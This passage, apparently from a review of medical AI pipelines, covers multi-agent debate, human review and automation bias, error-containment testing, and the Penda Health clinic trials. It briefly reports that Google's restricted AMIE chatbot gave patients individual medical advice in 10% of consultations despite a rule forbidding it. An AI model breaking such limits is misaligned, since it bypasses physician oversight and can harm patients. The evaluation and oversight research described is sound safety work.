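### Debates and councils

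In a debate, models read one another's answers before giving their final ones, which can correct errors or spread them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared three copies of a small open model that debated with three copies that reconsidered their answers alone. They repeated this with three different models on general questions. Debate raised accuracy by about one point over a simple vote, but it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when the copies worked alone. By the team's measure, three debating agents were equivalent to roughly one independent opinion.

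With one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answers that changed during debate could be predicted once the agent had read the others' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. The figure was 22% for agents that reconsidered alone. A pipeline that treats unanimity after a debate as a sign of confidence could therefore release some of its worst errors without review. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) adds that a strong model may give up a correct judgment to reach consensus with a weaker one. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) points out that agreement can also be shallow, because medical agents may settle on the same answer for incompatible reasons.

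Mixing models helps somewhat in diagnosis. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three agents discuss each case under a supervising model. On rare diseases, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 37.6% of cases, compared with 36.6% for three copies of it and 39.3% for a team of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 165 complex case reports, OpenAI's o4-mini alone got 53 right, three copies of it got 59, and the mixed team got 60, so most of the gain on those reports came without mixing models.

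*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reductions in harm. The researchers tested councils of four models from different developers on 100 written eye-care cases. The members answered independently and ranked one another's anonymous answers, then one member wrote a final version. Another language model judged 10% of the answers from the council of flagship models potentially harmful, compared with an average of 22.5% for its members working alone.

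Comparing a council with its members' average is lenient, because a hospital would choose the best member. In the council of faster, cheaper models, GPT-5.2 alone had a harm rate seven percentage points lower than the council's 16%. Misaghi and colleagues also report that omissions made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% for individual models. However, a smaller share of all council answers were harmful purely because of an omission, about 10% compared with 14% of individual answers.

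The order of the models also matters. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested teams of leading models on management plans for 100 cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Scores were 2.6 points higher when a model revised an answer from another developer's model than when it revised its own. Which model reviewed last mattered more, and some teams did worse than the best model alone.

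### Steps that do different jobs

Splitting work into several model steps can also help, even when the steps are not independent checks. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step system for strokes caused by a blocked artery. The first step summarizes the case, and the second works through four questions based on guidelines. The third must choose a clot-dissolving drug, mechanical removal of the clot, or standard medical treatment, or conclude that the patient has not had this kind of stroke. The team calls these steps agents, but the steps do not vote on the same question.

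The steps raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on treatment from 68.5% to 83.0% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 72.4% to 82.5% on cases from two Chinese hospitals and published case reports. Across the models tested, the average share of cases with fabricated content fell from 33.6% to 20.6% and the share with omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%, but both rates are still high for emergency decisions.

The guideline questions contributed most, adding 6.3 points to treatment accuracy, while the fixed choices added 3.8 and the summary 0.6. But the fixed choices lowered accuracy by 5.1 points in classifying the cause of the stroke, so a step that helps with one task can harm another. Part of the apparent gain may also come from scoring, because an automatic grader had to interpret free text from the models working alone, while the full system's answers were already in fixed categories. The study excluded patients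 with incomplete information. For these patients, a summary that omitted the time of the first symptoms could mislead both later steps.

Physicians who saw DeepSeek-R1's output chose the right treatment 88.6% of the time, compared with 73.1% without it. Yan and colleagues state that one physician judged each of the 161 cases in this part of the study, but the narrow margin of error they report would require roughly 12 times as many decisions, so the design is unclear. No group saw output from the model alone, so the comparison cannot show whether the three steps contributed to the improvement.

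Retrieval and debate complemented each other in *BLUEmed*, by You, Tran and colleagues (2026), a system that looks for wrong medical terms in clinical notes. One agent retrieves evidence from Mayo Clinic's website and another from WebMD, a consumer health site, so a gap in one source won't necessarily mislead both agents. If they disagree, each responds to the other's argument. A judge model that does not see the note then decides, and fixed rules can cancel an error flag, for example if neither agent has named both the wrong term and its correction.

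The team tested the system with GPT-4o on 597 notes, 311 of which contained an error that experts had inserted. The specificities below follow from the published precision and sensitivity.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with Mayo Clinic evidence | 58% | 59% | 58.6% |
| One agent with WebMD evidence | 62% | 53% | 57.8% |
| Debate without retrieval | 87% | 21% | 55.3% |
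| Debate with retrieval and fixed rules | 62% | 74% | 67.7% |

Debate without retrieval flagged most notes, whether or not they contained errors. The full system caught as many errors as the WebMD agent with far fewer false alarms. Adding worked examples to its instructions raised accuracy to 69.1%. You et al. did not test the system without its fixed rules, which mostly cancel flags and so may account for much of the drop in false alarms. In *MedGuards* (2026), which also looks for errors in clinical notes, adding debate to voting raised the detection score by only 2.0 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.2 with GPT-4o-mini.

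More than half of the notes in the *BLUEmed* test contained an error. If only 5% of a hospital's notes contained one, then for every 1,000 notes the full system would catch about 31 of the 50 errors and raise about 250 false alarms.

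## How much of what remains does human review catch?

Automatic checks let some dangerous drafts through and send clinicians a queue of flagged drafts, many of them harmless. How well clinicians handle both depends on what they see, when they see it, and whether they will disagree with a machine that is usually right.

### Four forms of review

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can miss |
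|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Every draft, usually with its sources | Errors in the data behind the draft, or anything a quick reading skips |
| Review of flagged cases | Only the drafts that a check has flagged | Every dangerous draft that the check did not flag |
| Later audit of a sample | Completed cases, sometimes with the outcome | Cases outside the sample |
| Intervention during the work | The agent's searches, tool calls and early conclusions | Errors that arise after the reviewer stops watching |

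For the 82-year-old man, the pipeline used an eight-month-old creatinine value and drafted apixaban 5 mg twice daily. If a doctor must approve every draft, the doctor sees that dose beside an accurate quotation from the label. Unless the screen also shows the date of the creatinine result, the doctor has to open the laboratory record to find the mistake. If the hospital reviews only flagged drafts and no check covers dates, nobody sees the draft before the man gets his tablets.

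An auditor who opens the case a month later can see the newer result of 1.7, which is in the record by then, but the man has already taken double the right dose for a month. Someone watching the agent could have stopped it when it first retrieved the old value, before anything depended on that value. Watching every run would take a lot of staff time, so people doing this kind of review need a signal for when to look.

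### Calculating what gets through

Suppose a pipeline writes N drafts and a share f of them is dangerous. Let r be the share of the dangerous drafts that a reviewer sees before anyone acts on them, and d the share of those that the reviewer stops. If a dangerous draft that gets through injures the patient with probability h, the expected number of injuries is

N × f × (1 − r × d) × h.

The table uses 1,000 drafts, 10 of them dangerous. It assumes that reviewers stop 60% of the dangerous drafts they see and that one in five of the dangerous drafts they don't stop causes an injury. The flags come from the looser check in the earlier example, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

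| Arrangement | Drafts reviewed | r | Dangerous drafts that get through | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every draft | 1,000 | 100% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Review of flagged drafts | 107 | 80% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Approval of a random tenth | 100 | 10% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Later audit of a random tenth | 100 | 0% | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Reviewing the flagged drafts protects patients almost as well as reviewing everything, with about a tenth of the reading. The audit prevents none of these injuries, but it can prevent later ones by leading someone to fix the cause. If the pipeline writes 1,000 drafts a week and an auditor reads 50 of them with the same 60% detection rate, the auditor will find about one dangerous draft every three weeks, while about 33 go out.

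### Rare errors and long queues

A 60% detection rate will probably change with the workload. Suppose a pharmacist has four hours to review the 1,000 drafts, and the chance of noticing an error after t seconds on a draft is 1 − exp(−t/60). This invented curve gives a 63% chance after one minute. The stricter check in the table has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| What the pharmacist reads | Drafts | Time for each | Detection rate | Dangerous drafts stopped, of 10 |
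|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 1,000 | 14 seconds | 21% | 2.1 |
| Drafts flagged by the stricter check | 306 | 47 seconds | 54% | 4.9 |
| Drafts flagged by the looser check | 107 | 135 seconds | 89% | 7.2 |

The more sensitive check now protects patients less, because it leaves the pharmacist about a third as much time to review each draft. Real queues can be much longer than these. In the Medicaid study, one arrangement flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages.

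Rare errors are hard to catch even when reviewers have plenty of time. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the pipeline is right 99% of the time, a doctor judging alone is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the doctor is right in 0.9% of all cases (0.90 × 0.01), and only the pipeline is right in 9.9% (0.10 × 0.99), so the pipeline is right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. A doctor who wanted only to be right as often as possible would always defer to the pipeline and catch none of its errors.

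Those odds change when the reviewer looks up information the pipeline did not use. A doctor who finds a creatinine of 1.7 in the laboratory system has a very good reason to overrule the draft's dose for the 82-year-old, while a different hunch alone gives little reason to do so.

People also tend to accept a machine's advice when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which is called automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covers aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributes the bias to how people divide limited attention among tasks.

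### Trials with wrong advice

The most direct way to estimate d is to give clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this kind, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite having completed a 20-hour course on AI. The other group had taken the same course, so the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

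Deliberately harmful advice can mislead physicians even more. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint in which 225 physicians read neurocritical-care cases with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice toward a harmful option, physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

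Physicians therefore avoided a harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, yet almost none realized anything was wrong with the system. A physician who rejects one poor recommendation without noticing a pattern may trust the next one as much as before. The 49.4% figure is probably closer to a worst case than to an everyday rate, because an accidental error, such as a stale laboratory value, is not designed to promote the most harmful option.

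In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice a system getting worse. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally none.

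Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly and 58% of the last ten. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they rejected 58% of the wrong advice, little better than guessing between the two possible answers. Afterward, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation. The accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly over the session, but the participants became less confident in them, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. People who believed the 96% figure had some reason to doubt themselves, as does a doctor who disagrees with a pipeline that is right 99% of the time. A real malfunction might be slower or more erratic, and the last block also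 paired each sound with the wrong picture, so the AI's errors may not fully explain the results there.

### Physicians who improved on poor advice

Critical care physicians did much better in a randomized experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 US physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Five specialists had rated every option beforehand. The AI advice came from a model that finds the 100 most similar episodes in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

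Across 6,928 past patients, the model's choices were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' choices. That advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, and the experiment used only complex cases. A physician who always followed the model's recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for decisions without advice. The improvement over unaided decisions could be due to chance, but the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is too large to be.

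Many physicians used a poor recommendation as a starting point, often keeping the suggested fluids and changing the blood-pressure drugs. When the advice was poor, plans close to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than unrelated plans. Even so, physicians chose the exact recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions with advice, compared with 8.0% without it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

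The sepsis physicians could see the facts of the case, and a good plan was often one step away from the bad one. A draft that recommends apixaban 5 mg twice daily based on an old creatinine value is a different problem because nothing in it looks wrong.

Pathologists also see the evidence themselves, because they look at the same slide as the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which the AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 of those 120 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, so rare errors do not always mislead reviewers. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have misread some of those slides both with and without the AI's help.

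The balance was worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which experts judged whether tumor cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. Across 560 judgments with AI advice, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of the judgments, but the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice, because the 560 include judgments with correct advice. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the estimates in those cases less accurate.

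### Do citations help reviewers or reassure them?

Citations should make review easier, because the reviewer can check the answer against its source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, written by Meta's open model Llama-4 Scout, and its sources. They rated whether each source supported that answer and could then change their own.

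The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of those correctly before seeing its answer, but only 31 (34%) afterward. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they finished with a wrong answer 67 times. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians who reviewed its answers. Exam questions favor a model in this comparison because they include all the information needed to answer them.

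Much depended on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | Good outcome | With apparent support | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopts CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keeps own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

By majority vote of the raters, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions with a supporting source and 65.8% of those without one, so apparent support was a useful clue to whether an answer was right. When a source seemed to support CORA, physicians corrected 93 of their own errors and abandoned 15 right answers. Relying on citations therefore helped far more often than it hurt, but the 15 abandoned answers are the kind of failure that a reviewer is supposed to prevent.

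The comparison does not prove that the citations caused those reversals. Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which answers came with supporting sources, and a physician already persuaded by a wrong answer may have judged its sources generously. The physicians also had to rate every source, which is more checking than a busy doctor is likely to do. To isolate the effect of citations, researchers would have to show physicians the same wrong answers with and without them.

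### Approval before the patient gets advice

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) tested a complete system for approval before action. They used a restricted version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that has since been replaced. The chatbot interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. It then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A supervising physician saw both beside the full transcript, could edit them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

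Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restriction. The supervisors did not know who had conducted the interview.

The supervisors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians rated the supervisors' decisions as appropriate in only half of the AMIE scenarios, and their usual complaint was that the supervisor had not edited the note properly. The edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four scenarios and worsened them in 13. Supervisors improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, in 12 of the early-career physicians' scenarios and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the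 early-career physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so supervisors had less to correct.

The supervisors could not correct some failures. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, more than either human group did, but the transcripts had no answers to the questions it did not ask. In 10% of the consultations, AMIE also gave individual medical advice during the interview, before any physician had approved it, even though a second agent screened every message for such advice.

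Supervising AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text did in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues did not insert known errors into the notes, so the trial cannot show what share of errors physicians catch. They also caution that the trial does not replicate existing clinical practice.

### Stepping in while the agents work

A reviewer who intervenes during a consultation needs to know when to do so. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* tested one possible signal in simulated consultations. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for five. GPT-4.1 played every part. The doctor agent gave its best diagnosis after each turn. A fault point was a turn where the diagnosis changed sharply, meaning that its cosine similarity to the previous diagnosis was in the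 lowest tenth of all turns. Many fault points came in the second or third turn, or at the start of the specialist consultation.

Another agent that knew the correct diagnosis, not a human, wrote a hint that pointed the doctor agent toward the right or wrong area of medicine. A right hint raised accuracy from 50% to 56%, or to 60% if it included reasoning. A wrong hint lowered it to 48%. The gains show what a reviewer who is never wrong could add.

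Wrong hints were more damaging in a set of 25 cases that had fault points in both the patient's and the specialist's part. The doctor agent got 15 of these right without hints, 19 with right hints in both parts, and 10 with wrong hints in both. Right hints therefore gained four cases and wrong ones lost five, so a reviewer helps only if more than 56% of their hints are right. When hints with reasoning were given in the patient's part alone, right hints gained one case and wrong ones lost seven, which raises the threshold to 88%. The set is too small for these thresholds to be precise, but a confident reviewer who is often wrong could clearly do more harm than good. Even right hints made the doctor agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early and skip the specialist.

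### What 100 or 500 patients can rule out

A clinic might loosen its review as a system builds up a good record. Suppose an AI prescribes creams and gels for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the reviewers find no errors, the method used above for PharmMesh's 81 runs gives an upper limit on the error rate, which is the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none. This limit assumes that reviewers recognize every error. If they recognize only a share d of errors, the limit for n patients is about 3/(n × d). The last column sets d to the share of CORA's errors that the physicians caught.

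| Patients without a detected error | Reviewers recognize all errors | 60% of errors | 34% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Even if the physician misses nothing and finds no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be one wrong prescription in 33. That rate may be acceptable for creams and gels, but it would be far too high for anticoagulants. Ruling out a rate of one dangerous anticoagulant dose per 1,000 patients would take about 3,000 patients without an error.

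The limits are also weaker for small groups. If 5% of the patients were pregnant, for example, the first 500 would include about 25 pregnant patients, and finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above 11%. Once the weekly samples begin, a problem could go unnoticed for some time, because at an error rate of 1%, a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would have an 18% chance of containing an error. An update to the AI would also weaken the earlier evidence, because the first 500 prescriptions would have come from the old version.

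### Would a better display help?

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these reviewers had poor tools. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that systems display uncertainty or explanations to help physicians detect errors. Researchers have tested such displays, with mixed results.

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. Expertise offers some protection, according to a study described in Columbia DBMI's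 *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a language model gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while the model's explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when it was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong.

Showing alternatives did not help in the sepsis experiment. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. They expected the longer lists to encourage independent thinking.

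| Display | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. Physicians who saw options to consider chose a listed plan more often than unaided physicians, whether or not the list was good. Opposing suggestions with similar confidence frustrated several physicians. Displaying uncertainty may therefore draw physicians' attention away from the patient's case.

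Another common proposal is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. In the heart-sound experiment, this did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that the order mattered less in a trial with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium*, the clinicians made better diagnoses than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but clinicians working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

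These displays mostly gave reviewers more of the AI's opinion. To catch the 82-year-old's wrong dose, a doctor would need the date of the creatinine result beside the draft and a link to the laboratory's latest value. To test that display fairly, researchers would insert stale results into realistic drafts and compare how many of those drafts doctors stop with and without the date.

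## How are these safeguards tested and monitored, and what do regulators require?

A pipeline can answer 95% of test questions correctly without any working safeguard, because most ordinary test cases contain no error for a safeguard to stop. To measure containment, testers have to insert errors and count how many reach the final advice.

Suppose testers replace the current creatinine with an old value in 200 apixaban cases. With the safeguards off, the old value changes the recommended dose in 80 of them. When the testers turn the safeguards on, the pipeline corrects or holds 60 of those 80 drafts and displays the other 20, so the containment rate is 60/80, or 75%. Counting all 180 cases without a displayed dose error as successes would suggest a rate of 90%, but in 120 of those cases the old value did not affect the dose, so there was no dose error to contain. The testers also need to run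 the 200 cases unaltered to count false alarms.

### Scoring each stage

Testers can find where a safeguard failed, which the containment rate does not show, by scoring each stage against an expected result, such as the correct creatinine value, label passage, calculator inputs or dose. They should score each stage twice, once with correct inputs and once with whatever the previous stage produced. The difference shows how much earlier errors lower that stage's score.

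Google researchers scored a consumer health agent in this way, though mostly with good inputs. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Gemini 2.0, a model family Google has since replaced. One agent analyzes data from wearable devices and medical records, another searches the web and medical literature, and a third coaches the user. The team tested each agent separately and then the whole system, using ten tasks and more than 7,000 ratings from experts and users.

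The separate scores revealed a weakness that a score for final answers could have hidden. The data agent's analysis plans earned 75.6% of the available points, compared with 53.7% for the underlying model alone. One item scored whether the plan included a check that the necessary data existed. The underlying model scored 5.3% on it and the agent 66.5%. An agent that skips this check may average three nights of sleep data and present the result as a monthly average.

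In the next stage, the agent turned plans into code, which passed 75.5% of 173 tests at the first attempt. But the researchers had selected highly rated plans and rewritten them by hand as precise specifications, so the result does not show how well the agent would write code from a poor plan. The researchers did not insert an error at one stage and follow it to the final answer in any of the ten tasks.

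*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a study in *Nature* had found safety gaps in 17% of the agent's summaries. The study appears to cover the same system. The percentage is hard to interpret without a definition of a safety gap, which could be a missing suggestion to see a doctor or a dangerous recommendation. In the 2025 paper, clinicians rated about 65% of the agent's health summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% for the underlying model. The safety gaps show why safety needs its own score, since a useful summary can still omit a warning.

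### Removing sources and replaying old cases

Testers can also damage the sources. For the apixaban pipeline, they might delete the label from the index, replace it with the rivaroxaban label, or cut the medication list in half. They should write down the acceptable responses beforehand. If the label is missing, the pipeline may report that it found no source or use the coded dose rule, but it must not cite a different drug's label. In experiments with inserted tool faults, agents often failed such tests.

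Developers can replay logged cases to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The log has to contain the retrieved passages, the record values, the tool results and the versions of the model, prompt and index. If it has only questions and answers, developers can compare the wording of two answers but can't find out why they differ.

Replaying a case can hide an error that was caused by a late laboratory result. By the time developers replay the 82-year-old's case, his creatinine of 1.7 has reached the table that the agent searches, so the pipeline retrieves it and recommends the right dose. Developers need to recreate the record as it stood at the time of the original query. They also need a frozen copy of the document index, because an updated agent may write a query that is not in the log.

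### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent trial, the pipeline processes real patients' data as it arrives, but clinicians do not see the output. Reviewers later compare that output with the care patients received. They should also check a sample of cases where the pipeline and the clinician agreed, because both may have used the same outdated result.

A silent trial can reveal missing data, slow responses and the number of alerts per day without exposing patients to bad advice, but it cannot show whether clinicians would notice a bad draft or ignore a good alert. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, ran its AI safety check silently, in what is called shadow mode, for clinicians without access to the tool. This let Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compare the alerts one group saw with those the other group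 would have seen.

Some problems appeared only in live use. When many clinics called the model at once, its advice arrived too late to help. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians work, and the engineers then reduced the average response time to under three seconds.

### A failure mode table for apixaban

No team can test every possible fault, so engineers often rank faults with a failure mode and effects analysis. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

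| Failure | Effect | Severity × frequency × difficulty | Product | Safeguard to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record query returns an old creatinine | Double the right dose | 8 × 5 × 8 | 320 | Date check and a second query to the laboratory |
| The medication list is incomplete | Missed interaction with itraconazole | 9 × 3 × 8 | 216 | Comparison with the number of drugs in the record |
| The search returns the rivaroxaban label | Dose based on the wrong rule | 7 × 3 × 6 | 126 | Check of the drug name in each passage |
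| The index contains an old label | Advice to use andexanet, which is no longer on sale | 7 × 4 × 4 | 112 | Daily comparison with the current label |
| The agent repeats an order after a timeout | Duplicate order | 7 × 2 × 3 | 42 | Unique order number |

If a date check lowers the first difficulty rating from 8 to 3, the product falls from 320 to 120. The risk has not necessarily fallen by the same proportion, because the ratings are only ranks, and a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. The products help a team decide what to test first, but the team should test any fault that could kill a patient, even if its product is low.

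### What published evaluations seldom measure

Most published studies of medical retrieval systems do not test them this thoroughly. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues) reviewed 157 studies found in searches up to May 2026.

| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A separate evaluation of retrieval | 47 of 157 | 30% |
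| A formal safety evaluation | 45 of 157 | 29% |
| Verification of individual claims, sentences or citations | 22 of 157 | 14% |
| Whether citations and sources were correct | 12 of 157 | 8% |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 | 6% |
| A prospective clinical study | 2 of 157 | 1% |
| Use or monitoring in real care | 3 of 157 | 2% |

Of the studies, 140 (89%) did all their evaluation offline. In 110 studies, the evaluation did not score retrieval separately and only judged the final output or gave examples, so a reader cannot tell whether a better search engine or a better prompt improved the answers. Human ratings are also often hard to assess, because only 26 of the 94 studies with human evaluators reported how well the evaluators agreed.

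Zhao and colleagues counted what the studies reported but did not rate their quality, so a study in the first row may still have measured retrieval badly. They list problems to look for in each setting, including weak abstention in simulated cases, poor handoffs in pilots and silent failure after release. They present the list as a synthesis of the gaps they found, and nobody has yet shown that following it prevents harm. None of their main categories covers fallbacks, which a team could test by turning off one source at a time.

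### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, Penda's tool, has the most evidence from real care. It runs when a clinician finishes entering a complaint, notes, tests, a diagnosis or drugs. It displays green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The tested version used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since been released.

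Korom and colleagues studied 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which visits involved the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with the tool for each visit spared an error |
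|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The two columns together imply that about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 29% of visits with it. Treatment error rates were about 55% without the tool and 48% with it, so the tool prevented some errors of both kinds, but most remained.

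The ratings were based on clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

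Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later measured patient outcomes in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the patient's group decided which events counted as treatment failures.

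Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585.

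The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They found no serious harm caused by the tool but note that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The team's review of 1,000 red alerts is more informative about the safeguard itself. Experts judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate, at least to some degree, in 42 cases (4.2%). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified, so good advice was evidently not enough to change what many clinicians did.

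That review covered only red alerts, so it cannot give the tool's sensitivity. To estimate how often the tool marked a dangerous plan green, the experts would have had to review a sample of green results too.

AI Consult resembles the last part of a retrieval pipeline, where software checks a plan and a clinician responds, but it does not search for documents or plan a series of steps. Korom and colleagues put a summary of the relevant guidelines into the model's instructions, so there was no search that could miss a guideline or return one for the wrong drug. The trial therefore provides good evidence about alerts in a busy clinic but little about containing retrieval errors.

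Penda's earlier system offers some support for fixed rules. In 2019 and 2020 the clinics introduced decision trees for common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines was above 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. The decision trees cannot account for the whole difference, because they covered few of the situations clinicians face and other quality programs ran at the same time.

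### What to watch after release

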